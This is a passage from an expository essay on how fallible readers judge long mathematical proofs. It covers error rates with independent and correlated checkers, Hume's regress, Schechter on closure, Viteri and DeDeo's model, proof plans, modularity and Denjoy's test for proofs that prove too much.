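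If a second reader works independently and catches nine in ten of the errors that the first reader left, the error rate falls to 1/10,000 per step. The 1,000 steps then have a 90 per cent chance of being free of errors, and the 10,000 steps have a 37 per cent chance. Each further reader of the same quality divides the rate by ten again, so a derivation ten times as long needs only one more reader to have the same chance of being free of errors.

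But the readers may have gone to the same university and learned from the same books. Suppose two of them were taught that the number N in a proof of this kind is always prime. This is false, since 923, the earlier example, is not prime, but both would accept a version of line 7 that made that claim.

Suppose the second reader still misses ten of every hundred errors the first reader left, but five of those ten are of a kind that nobody with her training would notice. Later readers catch none of those five and most of the other five. The table gives the chance that no errors remain in the derivation.

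| Readers after the first | 1,000 steps, independent | 1,000 steps, shared blind spots | 10,000 steps, independent | 10,000 steps, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 59% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95% | 99% | 61% |
| No limit | tends to 100% | tends to 95% | tends to 100% | tends to 61% |

A fourth similar reader therefore adds almost nothing on the longer derivation. A much worse reader with a different background could be more useful. If she caught only half of the remaining errors, but caught hidden ones as often as others, she would raise the figure from 61 per cent to 78. The first two rows are the same with or without blind spots, so a good result from one extra check does not show that more checks of that kind will keep helping.

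Errors within one derivation may also depend on each other, and the formula can then underestimate the chance of having none. With e at 1/1000, 10,000 steps contain ten errors on average. If errors come in bunches of ten, perhaps because the reader gets tired on some afternoons, there is one bunch on average, and the chance of no errors is about 37 per cent. However the errors depend on each other, the chance of at least one is never more than n times e. So if e is one in a million, the chance that 10,000 steps contain no errors is at least 99 per cent.

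A second argument for the same conclusion can also help. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, compare a single line of 2k steps, all of them necessary, with two independent lines of k steps, either of which is sufficient. If each step has a chance e of being wrong, the single line fails with probability 1 − (1 − e)²ᵏ, and both shorter lines fail with probability (1 − (1 − e)ᵏ)². For k = 100 and e = 1/1000, these probabilities are 18 per cent and 0.9 per cent.

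### A wrong step and a true theorem

None of these figures is the chance that the theorem is true, since a flawed proof can still have a true conclusion.

Let F be the chance that a derivation is flawless, and r the chance that its conclusion is true if the derivation is flawed. Assuming the axioms are true, the chance that the theorem is true is F + (1 − F)·r. If F is 37 per cent and r is 95 per cent, that chance is about 97 per cent. If r is only 50 per cent, because the result is surprising and nobody has other grounds for it, the chance is 68 per cent.

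For the derivation of 10,000 steps with a single reader, F is so small that the result is practically r. A person who believes such a theorem is relying on how often flawed proofs have true conclusions, and the time the reader spent on it hardly matters. There is some reason to think that r is often high in mathematics. Joshua Schechter (2013), in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, remarks that when mathematicians believe they have a proof of a claim, there typically is a proof of it "or of some related result". The last phrase is a large concession, since a related result may be a weaker theorem with an extra condition. Knowing r also doesn't help anyone tell whether this particular argument is valid.

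### Hume's regress

David Hume considered how confident a reader should be when she knows she makes mistakes, in a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) on scepticism about reason. In a passage that Schechter quotes, Hume grants that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are infallible, but says that we are apt to depart from them when we apply them. He argues that we therefore have to check each judgement with a second one about how far we can trust ourselves, which should depend on our record and on how intricate the question is. He concludes that "all knowledge degenerates into probability" as a result.

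So far this agrees with the arithmetic. Hume also observed that a mathematician's confidence grows each time he goes over his proof, grows more when his friends approve, and is greatest when the learned world agrees. He noted that merchants do not rely on an accountant's skill alone, but also arrange their accounts to provide a further check.

John Locke compared knowledge from a long train of proof to a face reflected from one mirror to another, dimmer each time. Schechter finds this puzzling, because if every step is correct, the conclusion fits the world as well as the premises do. He thinks Hume gave a better explanation of the problem by pointing to our awareness that we are fallible.

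Hume then argued that the second judgement is also fallible, so it needs correcting by a third, and the third by a fourth. He claimed that each correction weakens the original belief, and that no belief would be left at the end because nothing finite can survive endless reduction. He thought nature stops us from actually losing all belief this way, and he took this as a sign that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning.

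The second part of the argument does not work. Suppose a reader is 99 per cent confident in a theorem because she is right about such proofs 99 times in 100. She then reflects that she may have misjudged her reliability. If the true figure is as likely to be 99.5 as 98.5 per cent, her confidence should stay at 99. As Schechter notes, we need not think that our confidence is more often too high than too low, so there is no reason for it to dwindle.

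Even endless reductions need not bring confidence down to zero. If the first correction removed a hundredth of the remaining confidence, the second a thousandth, the third a ten-thousandth and so on, a reader who began fully confident would end at about 98.9 per cent. Hume's argument works only if the corrections do not shrink too quickly, and he gives no reason to assume this. His conclusion is also odd, because having zero confidence in the theorem means being certain that it is false, and the same argument could then be applied to that certainty.

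A reader should still allow once for her own rate of error, as well as she can estimate it. For a long derivation, that allowance may already be large.

### Doubting a deduction that was correct

Schechter used this to argue against closure, the principle that someone who competently deduces a conclusion from justified beliefs is justified in believing that conclusion.

Arguments from many premises were already a problem for closure. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, a person may be justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose, but she is not justified in concluding that they all will, because she knows that one will win. Each premise carries a small risk of being false, and the risks add up. An argument from one premise seems to avoid this problem, because if P entails Q, then Q is at least as probable as P. Many philosophers who gave up the general principle therefore kept closure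 for single premises.

Schechter describes a thinker who makes a very long sequence of simple deductions, each with one premise, using each conclusion as the next premise. She makes no mistakes, starts from a justified belief, and has no other evidence about anything later in the sequence. At the end she ought to think it likely that she went wrong somewhere, so Schechter argues that she is not justified in believing the final conclusion. Yet it would be arbitrary to blame any particular step. His diagnosis is that the confidence she is entitled to falls very slightly with each step, so closure must fail at some step, however simple.

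Schechter considers several responses. One, which he takes from Timothy Williamson's work on knowledge, is that she is justified in believing the conclusion but not in believing that she is justified. Schechter replies with Adam Elga's case of a pilot who works out which way to turn, then learns that at this altitude he probably has hypoxia, which impairs reasoning without the sufferer noticing. The pilot is in fact unaffected and his calculation is right, but it would still be irresponsible of him to turn the plane without checking again. Schechter thinks the best explanation is that the pilot is not justified in believing the result. Philosophers still disagree about the extent to which such doubts can defeat justification. Conee's *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* examines Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's argument that their power to do so is limited.

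Another way out adapts an argument by David Lewis. A consumer magazine cannot coherently publish a survey that rates a rival's advice above its own, because readers would have to trust its survey over its other recommendations. Perhaps a person likewise cannot coherently believe that her own most basic rules of reasoning are unreliable. Schechter doubts this, partly because it would mean that someone who watched a film of a person reasoning badly, and concluded that the person used an unreliable rule, would have to withdraw that conclusion on discovering that the person was herself. Even if Lewis's argument works, it covers only bad rules and not the misapplication of good ones, which is the danger that grows with the length of a derivation.

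A third worry is that if no rule is safe, nobody is permitted to follow any rule without monitoring, and reasoning becomes impossible. Schechter answers that people should monitor their reasoning as much as is reasonable given their abilities, and stop when more monitoring would take too much time or effort. Too much monitoring may introduce more errors than it corrects.

A later paper, *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure*, accepts that the thinker ends up without justification but explains the loss differently. Its example is Sue, who deduces B from A, then ten years later seems to remember B and deduces C from it, and so on for seventy years until she reaches H. She should not be confident of H. But when she first deduced B, her justification for it may have been as good as her justification for A, and it then weakened over the next ten years as her memory faded. If the intervals are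 one second, each loss is tiny, but the losses still add up over enough steps. On this account, closure survives because the justification is lost between the deductions.

The same paper argues that a successful deduction can give knowledge even if it had a high chance of failing. In its example, an enemy has a chip put into the brain of a logician, Beth, that will ruin nine in ten of her deductions. She does not know about the chip, and this time it does not activate. Intuitively, she knows what she has deduced. She was lucky to reason well, but given that she did, it was no accident that her belief was true.

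The case of Beth is persuasive about what she knows, but it works because she is unaware of the chip, whereas Schechter's thinker knows that she makes mistakes. The appeal to memory is less convincing as a complete explanation. Someone who never forgot anything, but knew that she misapplied a rule once in a thousand steps, would seem to have good reason for doubt after 10,000 steps. The paper replies that such cases are unrealistic and that it is no longer clear what to think about them, which seems too quick when the description includes the person's error rate.

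The disagreement affects what the reader should do. If she loses justification between steps, she can prevent much of the loss by writing down what she proved and how. If she loses it at the steps, good notes will not restore it, and she or someone else has to check the steps again.

Schechter also argues that closure looks so obvious because the usual examples are either deductions short enough that the risk of error is negligible, or mathematical proofs that people have checked extensively and compared with examples and with what experts expected.

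### Claims that support one another

Scott Viteri and Simon DeDeo tried to explain how mathematicians become nearly certain of long proofs despite making mistakes. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, a revised version of their paper, models a reader who uses both directions of the dependency graph. Believing a premise makes her more inclined to believe what follows from it, and seeing a consequence that looks right makes her more inclined to believe the premise. Viteri and DeDeo call this second kind of support abductive, after the philosopher C. S. Peirce's term for reasoning backwards from a conclusion to what would make it true.

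In the model, which comes from the physics of magnets, the reader regards each claim as true or false. She considers one claim at a time and compares it with its neighbours, the claims it uses and the claims that use it. If most of them have the opposite value, she changes her mind about the claim. Otherwise she usually keeps her judgement, but she changes it with a small probability that shrinks as more neighbours agree with it.

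The error rate sets the probability that she changes her mind about a claim. At a rate of 1 per cent, she does so 1 per cent of the time if the neighbours that agree with the claim outnumber those that disagree by one, and about once in a million times if the margin is three. She starts with a charitable bias towards believing each claim, 75 per cent in the main runs, and looks over each claim about ten times on average. Her degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time she regards it as true.

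Viteri and DeDeo ran this on the graphs of 48 proofs written with the proof assistant Coq, including the Pythagorean theorem and the four-colour theorem, and on five graphs that they assembled by hand from texts: Euclid's *Elements*, Apollonius's *Conics*, an algebra textbook by Herstein, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a recent paper in group theory. The machine-aided graphs are much finer, with nearly 400 steps for every numbered claim in Euclid. When an expansion grew very large, they generally stopped at the first depth that gave more than 10,000 claims. In both kinds of graph, most claims use only a few others, while a small number support a great many.

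With an error rate of 1 per cent, the reader's belief in the final theorem was above 99 per cent for most of the machine-aided proofs. For the four-colour theorem, whose graph has 12,407 claims, it was 98.9 per cent. If those claims formed a simple chain and each step had a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of an error-free chain would be less than 1 in 10⁵⁴. Among the hand-built graphs, belief was above 99.9 per cent for Euclid and Apollonius and between 94 and 96 per cent for the other three.

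As the error rate falls, belief rises abruptly from uncertainty to near-certainty, much as a metal becomes magnetic when it cools past a certain temperature. Influence weakens along any single path through the graph, but the number of paths between two claims can grow fast enough to make up for it. Viteri and DeDeo note that this cannot happen in a chain, or in a tree where each claim has a limited number of branches, which are the shapes that needed the least memory in the pebble game. A line that many others use adds to what a checker must remember, but in this model such lines let different parts of the proof support one another.

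The effect also needs a balance between forward and backward support. With a 10 per cent error rate for forward steps, increasing trust in backward support first raised belief in the four-colour theorem above 90 per cent and then lowered it. A reader who trusts her sense of the conclusion too much will reject the whole proof if she comes to doubt the conclusion, because the axioms have too little influence to change her mind. Doubt can spread through a graph as easily as belief, although it tends to stay within closely linked groups of claims.

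This is a plausible account of how people come to believe proofs, but it does not show that they are right to believe them. Logically, line 7 of the proof about primes needs all four of its premises, and if one is false, the other three do not make up for it. In the model, however, each premise the reader accepts makes her more inclined to accept line 7, whatever she thinks of the others. Extra links therefore strengthen her belief even where a valid proof would need every one of them to hold.

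The model also does not represent whether a step is valid. Its inputs are a graph, an error rate and a starting bias. Two readers who had learned that N is always prime could substitute that claim for line 7 and become more confident of it because it fits well with everything around it. A false theorem with a similar graph would produce the same near-certainty. Viteri and DeDeo say that they are describing how people reason in practice, not offering a formal justification. They acknowledge that a proof with a logical error could lead mathematicians to believe its conclusion "incorrectly but explosively". They suggest that fatal errors might change a proof's structure so that the jump to certainty does not occur. Testing this would require a comparable collection of invalid proofs.

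## What a grasp of the overall structure consists of

The reader in Viteri and DeDeo's model knows which claims in a proof support which others, but not what any of them is for. Poincaré thought that someone in this position has not understood the proof, even if she has checked every line. In *Science and Method* he wrote that for some people, understanding a proof consists of checking that each syllogism obeys the rules, but most also want to know why the syllogisms come in this order rather than another. They feel that they have missed something if the steps look arbitrary rather than chosen by someone who has the goal in view throughout. In *Understanding in Mathematics*, the philosophers Hamami and Morris start from this passage and try to work out what the missing understanding is.

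Suppose somebody adds the line "N + 1 is not a multiple of 8" to the nine-line proof about primes. The line follows from lines 1 and 2, because N + 1 is 4 times a product of odd primes, so a checker would accept it. But it has no purpose in the proof, since no later line uses it. A reader can see this in the dependency graph, where no arrow leaves the line. However, the reader can't learn from the graph why line 2 subtracts 1 instead of adding it.

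A proof can be puzzling in this way even if it is short enough to take in at once, in which case a better memory would not help the reader. The logician Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives this example: if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 4² + 7². One proof is the identity (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)², which anyone can check by multiplying out. Avigad thinks it leaves the result mysterious. He prefers a second proof, which uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Every sum of two squares is a norm, so the product of two such sums is also a norm, and therefore a sum of two squares.

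Interpreters of Poincaré disagree about what is missing when a reader has checked every step of a proof but doesn't grasp the whole. Detlefsen thinks the reader lacks a kind of inference that is mathematical and not merely logical. Folina stresses what Poincaré called a proof's architecture, meaning how its parts connect. Avigad takes Poincaré to link justification with discovery, so that understanding a proof involves seeing how somebody could have found it. Folina's and Avigad's readings are easier to test than Detlefsen's, because one can ask a reader to name the parts of a proof or to explain how its author might have thought of a step.

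### Chess positions and the size of an item

The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that people can keep about four items in working memory. Line 7 of the example needs five pebbles, so by that estimate it is slightly too much for anyone who treats each line as a separate item. Few readers struggle with it, presumably because they combine lines into what psychologists call chunks, groups of things remembered as one item. Lines 5 and 6, together with factorization into primes, form the single thought that an odd number that leaves remainder 3 must have a prime factor that does too.

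The best-known evidence for chunks comes from chess. In the early 1970s William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to set it up again from memory. Strong players did much better than weak ones when the position came from a real game, but most of their advantage disappeared when the experimenters had placed the pieces at random. So their advantage came mostly from recognizing familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembering each group as one item, rather than from better memory in general.

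Poincaré thought that chess required a kind of memory he lacked, whereas in a proof the general course of the reasoning helped him. The experiments suggest that the arrangement of the pieces helps strong chess players in much the same way. This supports his view that order can reduce the demand on memory, but it undermines his contrast between chess and proof. He may have played badly only because he had not learned enough of the patterns.

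But the comparison is inexact. The players were asked to recall what they had seen, not to judge whether a line of play was sound. Their chunks also came from long familiarity with similar positions, while a new proof may combine its steps in a way no reader has seen before. And pieces form a chunk because they often occur together, whereas the lines in one part of a proof are grouped by a shared purpose, which a reader can sometimes work out on a first reading.

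### A proof as the record of a plan

Published proofs sometimes come with a plan. *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs* (Hamami and Morris, 2019) quotes one from a paper in the *Annals of Mathematics* on the λg conjecture. The proof first shows that the conjecture is equivalent to a certain formula, then that the formula satisfies a set of linear relations, and finally that these relations have at most a one-dimensional space of solutions. A reader who doesn't know what the conjecture is about, and can't check any of the steps, can still see roughly how the proof works. She understands that the formula satisfies the relations and that, apart from a constant factor, nothing else does, which gives her some grasp of the structure.

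Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Rationality in Mathematical Proofs*, compare a written proof to a travel diary that records the moves that took a traveller to her destination. Random moves would rarely have got her there, so a reader expects a reason behind each one. Hamami and Morris take their idea of a plan from the philosopher of action Michael Bratman, who holds that people with limited mental resources reach complicated goals by forming general intentions first and filling in the details later.

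In a proof, every intention is to establish one statement from certain others. If a single inference will do it, the prover makes that inference. Otherwise she replaces the intention with a subplan, a short ordered list of further intentions that would together achieve it. To show that every whole number has some property, she might plan a proof by induction or deal separately with the even and the odd numbers. The plan of the whole proof is a tree with the theorem at the top, a subplan under each intention that needs one, and single inferences at the ends of the branches.

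For instance, one proof that n² + 3n is always even treats even and odd n separately. If n = 2k, the expression equals 2(2k² + 3k), and if n = 2k + 1, it equals 2(2k² + 5k + 2). The step that combines the cases comes last on the page, but it belongs to the first decision in the plan, because there is no point in splitting the proof into cases unless they can be combined. Someone who wants to recover the plan therefore starts with its main decisions and works down to the steps under each one, instead of following the order of the page as a checker does.

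Hamami and Morris propose that a reader understands a proof if she can reconstruct the tree and reproduce for herself the reasoning that led from each intention to its subplan. She may be able to do both for some branches but not others, so understanding comes in degrees, and one can identify exactly which part of a proof she has not understood.

They illustrate the difference between the conditions with a very short proof about groups that James McKay published in 1959. A group is a collection of elements with an associative operation that combines any two of them into an element of the group. One element, written 1, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element has an inverse, which combines with it to give 1. McKay proved that if a group has n elements and the prime p divides n, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p.

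McKay considers all strings of p elements whose product is 1. The first p − 1 elements can be chosen freely and determine the last, so there are nᵖ⁻¹ strings. He puts two strings in the same class if moving elements from the front of one to the back turns it into the other. A string of p equal elements is in a class of its own, and because p is prime, every other class has p members. The classes with one member correspond to the solutions of xᵖ = 1. If there are r classes with one member and s with p members, then r + sp = nᵖ⁻¹. Since p divides both nᵖ⁻¹ and sp, it divides r.

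Each step is easy, and a careful reader can also reconstruct the tree, in which McKay counts the strings in two ways and compares the totals. The reader may still have no idea why anyone would think to count those strings.

McKay gives the reason in the introduction, using the case p = 2. In the group's multiplication table, the element 1 appears exactly once in each row. Away from the diagonal, the 1s come in pairs, because if ab = 1 then ba = 1. So if the number of rows is even, the number of 1s on the diagonal is also even, and each of those 1s corresponds to a solution of x² = 1. In the six-element group that Hamami and Morris use as an illustration, four of the 1s are on the diagonal and two are off it. The strings of p elements generalize the pairs ab, and moving elements from front to back generalizes swapping a and b. A reader who has seen the table could come up with McKay's subplan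 alone, or at least see why it was worth trying.

This account seems right about what was missing from the reader's understanding of McKay's proof. But it attributes the plan to the person who produced the proof, which is awkward when no person did. Hamami and Morris accept that if a computer found the same proof by random search, they would be reluctant to say that any plan lay behind it. The reader could still treat the proof as if somebody had planned it and construct her own plan to fit the text, but more than one plan may fit.

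Recovering the plan of a proof also doesn't guarantee understanding why the theorem is true. Tappenden, in *Proof Style and Understanding in Mathematics I*, quotes Michael Atiyah on a theorem he proved without seeing why it was true. This worried him for five or six years, until he understood why it had to be true and got a completely different proof. He presumably knew the plan of the first proof, since it was his own.

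### Getting the nine lines back

The nine-line proof has a plan with four parts, which match the top level of the version in Lamport's style.

| Part | What it is for | Its lines | Lines that other parts use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build N | To get a number that leaves remainder 3 and that no prime on the list divides | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Find q | To show that N has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3 | 3 to 7 | 7 |
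| Compare q with the list | To show that q cannot be on the list | 8 | 8 |
| Conclude | To reject the assumption that the list was complete | 9 | none |

Suppose a reader remembers only what the parts are for. She needs a number N that no prime on the list divides, and Euclid's usual method is to add 1 to a multiple of the primes' product, or subtract 1 from it. She has forgotten which multiple to take and whether to add or subtract. But she also needs N to have a prime factor that leaves remainder 3, so she asks how N could lack one. N could be even, or all its prime factors could leave remainder 1, in which case N would too. So she wants an odd N that leaves remainder 3, and 4·p₁···pₙ − 1 is one. She has now recovered lines 2 to 7. She recovers line 8 by asking what would happen if q were on the list, and line 9 by remembering what she assumed.

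A player of the pebble game who has forgotten a line must derive it again from its premises. This reader instead reconstructs the line from what it has to achieve. The rules of the game do not allow for this, because it requires knowledge that is not in the graph, in this case Euclid's method. Without that knowledge, she would have to remember the formula for N as an arbitrary string of symbols, and the plan would save her much less memorization.

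She might also arrive at a different formula, such as 2·p₁···pₙ + 1. This works too, because the product is odd, so twice the product leaves remainder 2 on division by 4, and adding 1 makes the remainder 3. For the list 3, 7, 11 the formula gives 463, a prime that leaves remainder 3. Her proof would be correct but different from the printed one. Rebuilding a proof from its plan can therefore convince a reader that the theorem is true, but to find out whether the printed proof is valid, she has to compare it with her own.

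One can also test whether someone has grasped the plan. Avigad has long argued that to say someone understands a proof is to credit them with certain abilities, and in 2008 he listed eleven. They include giving an outline, saying where the proof uses a particular hypothesis, and seeing the proof as an adaptation of another. Hamami and Morris attribute five of the eleven to grasping the plan, two to verification, and four to general mathematical skill.

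A suitable test of a reader's grasp of the nine lines is to ask whether the proof can be adapted to primes that leave remainder 2 on division by 3. She should be able to replace 4 with 3, take N = 3·p₁···pₙ − 1, and confirm that every part of the plan still works. A second question is whether it can be adapted in the same way to primes that leave remainder 4 on division by 5. If 19 were the only such prime, the same formula would give 5·19 − 1 = 94 = 2·47, and both factors leave remainder 2. A reader who has the plan can explain that the failure is at line 5. The only possible remainders there were 1 and 3, so ruling out 1 left only 3, but on division by 5, ruling out 1 leaves 2, 3 and 4. Somebody who had only checked the nine lines would have no particular reason to look at line 5.

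### Parts that hide their contents

Avigad (2017), in *Modularity in mathematics*, describes structure as a feature of the text itself, regardless of who planned it. He calls a complex system modular if it can be divided into components that interact in limited ways. He credits the classic study of such systems to a 1962 essay by Herbert Simon, who called them "nearly decomposable" and never used the word "modular". In a modular system, one can describe what a component does without describing how it does it. The components depend on each other only through precise specifications, which engineers call interfaces, and any complications inside a component are invisible from outside.

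In mathematics, the statement of a lemma is an interface that hides the proof, so a reader who knows the statement can use it without thinking about the proof. Avigad remarks that a proof is generally easier to work through if the reader has to keep fewer pieces of information in mind at each stage. In the nine lines, the second part hides lines 3 to 6.

More of the first part could be hidden from the later lines. Line 8 uses the formula for N, so a writer who switched to 2·p₁···pₙ + 1 would have to rewrite line 8 as well as lines 2 to 4. If the first part ended by stating that N leaves remainder 3 and that no prime on the list divides it, the later lines could use those two facts instead of the formula. The writer could then change the formula without rewriting line 8, and if someone found a mistake in it, she would only need to check whether the two facts still held.

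Hermann Weyl, whom Tappenden also quotes, complained of having to follow a complicated chain of conclusions blindly, "link by link". He said mathematicians first want an overview of the aim and of the road. In his account, which resembles Avigad's, they get one by separating the aspects of a subject, giving each its own small group of assumptions, and then recombining the results. Weyl called the recombining purely mechanical and thought the art was in the separating. If so, a well-divided proof should be easy to check at the top level, though someone still has to check the steps within each part.

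### How fallible readers could judge long proofs

In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) starts from the accumulation of small errors described earlier. Avigad defends what philosophers call the standard view, that an informal proof is correct only if a formal derivation corresponds to it. Even a simple theorem may need thousands of formal steps, yet mathematicians obviously judge at least some proofs reliably.

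His explanation is that they do not treat a proof as one long list of steps. Someone who has read *Pride and Prejudice* can talk reliably about the characters and their motives, but not about how often the letter p occurs. If judging a proof is more like describing characters than counting letters, there is some hope of getting it right. He then looks for habits that would make this true.

Comparing a proof with a similar one the reader already knows reduces how much they have to examine. The numbers a + bi from the proof about sums of squares, where a and b are whole numbers, factor into primes in essentially one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. A reader who knows the proof for ordinary whole numbers can concentrate on where the two proofs differ, such as in how to measure the size of a remainder.

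Others make errors easier to notice. Avigad recalls a talk in which Jonathan Borwein showed a sum of nonnegative terms for which a computer program had given a negative answer. Borwein thought it was good that the answer was so obviously wrong, because people tend to accept wrong answers that look right. Mathematicians get a similar benefit when they state a lemma more generally than they need to, because a bolder claim is easier to refute. For example, line 6 is true for division by any number, not only by 4. A reader who states it that way can test it on 8 and 15, which both leave remainder 1 when divided by 7, and find that their product, 120, does too.

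Mathematicians also look for more than one way to reach the same result, since independent arguments seldom all fail together. The two formulas for N are a small example, because a reader who doubted one could use the other. But both proofs rely on lines 5 and 6, so a mistake in either line would invalidate both. Alternative routes through a real proof probably share many steps too.

Avigad gives reasons to expect these habits to help but does not measure how much they do. His observations seem fairly uncontroversial. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, calls Avigad's argument insightful and maintains that its observations do not threaten critics of the standard view.

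In his 2026 essay, Avigad goes further and suggests that mathematicians become confident in proofs by understanding them rather than by checking them formally. This is close to the bolder reading of Poincaré, on which seeing how an argument fits together is itself evidence for its conclusion. The habits Avigad describes help explain how it could be evidence. A reader who has a clear plan of the proof knows what each part must achieve, so she can test that part against examples. If the printed argument for it fails, she can often see another way to achieve the same thing.

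This evidence gives good reason to think that a valid proof exists close to the one in the paper, which is slightly different from what a step check establishes. Avigad points out that a referee may credit a paper with proving a theorem while noting that one of its lemmas is wrong as stated, provided the repair is minor. Such evidence may be all a mathematician wants, but it is not enough for someone who needs to know whether every line is correct.

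### How mathematicians read proofs

If a grasp of structure guides checking, we might expect expert readers to look for the plan before going through the lines. The mathematics education researchers Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos interviewed mathematicians, who often said that they read published proofs for ideas to use in their own work, and that they paid attention both to the overall method and to how particular steps followed. In the researchers' view, mathematicians judging whether a proof is valid often skim it for its main idea before reading the parts carefully.

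Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tested this by recording the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates as they read short purported proofs and decided whether they were valid. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on the formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth between lines more often, as one would expect if they were working out why one line followed from another. Inglis and Alcock did not find the initial skim mathematicians had described, and suggested that people's reports of how they read may be unreliable.

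Weber and Mejía-Ramos reanalysed the same recordings and concluded that skimming was frequent after all. The question is difficult partly because it is unclear what counts as skimming. A reader who goes quickly through a proof and then returns to two of its lines has arguably skimmed it, but an average over many readings can obscure this pattern. We also cannot tell from her eye movements what she was looking for on the first pass. And because these proofs were short, the readers hardly needed a plan to keep track of them, so the recordings are little evidence of how anyone reads a fifty-page proof.

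## Which errors a grasp of structure catches and which it misses

The bolder reading of Poincaré, which treats a view of the whole argument as evidence, can only be right if mistakes tend to make the overall structure look wrong. Some do, but a false step can also leave the structure unchanged, and several famous wrong proofs lasted for years because their plans looked fine.

### Mistakes that show in the plan

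A missing case is often easier to notice by knowing the plan than by checking each line. Suppose someone proving that n² + 3n is always even shows it for even n and then stops. Every line is correct. A step check would reject the inference from even n to all n if it were written down, but writers usually leave it out. A reader who knows that the plan is to treat even and odd n separately will see that the odd case is missing.

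An unused lemma can also be a sign of an error, because the writer presumably included it for a reason. If line 7 of the proof about primes cited only lines 3, 4 and 5, line 6 would be unused. A reader who wondered why line 6 was there would find that line 7 doesn't follow without it.

If a proof never uses one of the theorem's hypotheses, the same lines prove the theorem without that hypothesis. So if the theorem is false without it, the proof must contain a mistake. Arnaud Denjoy (1947), in *The Mechanism of Mental Operations among Mathematicians*, described a problem where this matters. A point moves endlessly on the surface of a ring, under forces that do not change with time, and no path closes up. The motion is stable if the point keeps coming back as close as one likes to every place it has been. Instability is possible if the forces vary continuously, even if they also have first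 derivatives. With a suitable condition on second derivatives, the motion is always stable. Any proof of stability that never uses the condition on second derivatives is therefore wrong, even if every line looks correct.

But an unused hypothesis usually doesn't mean the derivation is wrong. Denjoy thought that a property almost always follows from only some of the conditions in a problem, and that the rest get in the way. Poincaré had assumed far smoother forces than the question about the ring needed, and he expected the wrong answer. An unused hypothesis exposes an error only if the reader knows that the theorem is false without it.

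### Proving too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something false. Denjoy credited Poincaré with a systematic test for this. One gives the words of the argument new meanings, checks that the assumptions are still true, and then checks whether the conclusion is still true.

His example is Euclid's postulate that exactly one parallel to a given straight line passes through any point off the line. Poincaré took a fixed sphere and used the word "line" for any circular arc inside it that meets the sphere at right angles. He measured length with a ruler that shrinks as it approaches the sphere, so that the sphere is infinitely far away. With these meanings, a "line" is still the shortest path between two points, and only one passes through any two points. But infinitely many "lines" through a point off a given "line" never meet it. Euclid's postulate therefore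 can't be proved from the other assumptions of geometry, because the same proof would apply word for word to these arcs, for which the postulate is false.

A distinguished doctor once sent Denjoy a proof of the parallel postulate. The doctor was nearly certain that he had made a mistake, but neither he nor his friends could find it. Denjoy went through the theorems in order, checking whether each was true of the lines in Poincaré's model of non-Euclidean geometry, and stopped at the first that was not. The doctor had assumed that an angle can move about in a plane without changing size while its sides stay perpendicular to two fixed lines.

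If the fixed lines cross, they form a four-sided figure with the sides of the moving angle, and two of its corners are right angles. In ordinary geometry the four angles total 360 degrees, so the moving angle cannot change. Under Poincaré's meanings the total is less than 360 degrees, and the shortfall grows with the figure's area, so the moving angle shrinks as the figure gets larger. The doctor's assumption is true only if Euclid's postulate is true.

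The method works because some line must be the first to be false under the new meanings, and a false line cannot follow from true ones. Denjoy could therefore find a bad step without following any of the doctor's inferences. There might have been other bad steps, since a badly argued line can still be true under the new meanings. The method also requires an interpretation that makes the assumptions true and the conclusion false, and none exists if the theorem follows from the assumptions, however bad the proof is.

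### The same plan with a false line

A small change to the nine-line proof produces a bad proof of a true theorem, that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4. The writer swaps the two remainders and changes the sign in line 2. Lines 4 and 5 stay the same, and lines 1 and 9 change only in which primes they mention.

| Line | Original | Variant | Does the variant's step hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
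| 2 | Let N = 4·p₁···pₙ − 1. | Let N = 4·p₁···pₙ + 1. | yes |
| 3 | N leaves remainder 3. | N leaves remainder 1. | yes |
| 6 | If several numbers all leave remainder 1, so does their product. | If several numbers all leave remainder 3, so does their product. | no |
| 7 | Some prime factor q of N leaves remainder 3. | Some prime factor q of N leaves remainder 1. | yes, given line 6 |
| 8 | q divides N + 1 as well as N, and therefore divides 1. | q divides N − 1 as well as N, and therefore divides 1. | yes, given line 7 |

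The error is in line 6. In the earlier example, where 5 was the only prime on the list, the factors 3 and 7 both leave remainder 3, but their product, 21, leaves remainder 1.

The dependency graph still has the same twelve arrows, and the plan has the same four parts, each with the same purpose. Line 6 is still meant to show that not every prime factor has the wrong remainder. Whether it succeeds depends on how remainders multiply, which is not part of the plan.

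Testing examples may not expose the mistake either. The new line 6 is true for any odd number of factors, so a reader who tried 3·7·11 = 231 would find nothing wrong. The recipe also works for some lists. With 5 and 13 on the list, N is 261 = 3·3·29, and 29 is a new prime that leaves remainder 1. With 5, 13 and 17, N is 4,421, which is itself prime and leaves remainder 1. The recipe fails again when 29 is added to the list, because N is then 128,181 = 3·42,727, and both of these primes leave remainder 3.

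Denjoy's test cannot refute the whole argument, because its conclusion is true, but the reader can apply the same idea to one part. Lines 3 to 7 use only the facts that N is odd, is greater than 1 and leaves remainder 1. If they were sound, every such number would have a prime factor that leaves remainder 1, but 9 = 3·3 does not. Her grasp of the structure can therefore help her find the mistake by showing her which facts each part relies on and so which general claim to test, though she still has to test it.

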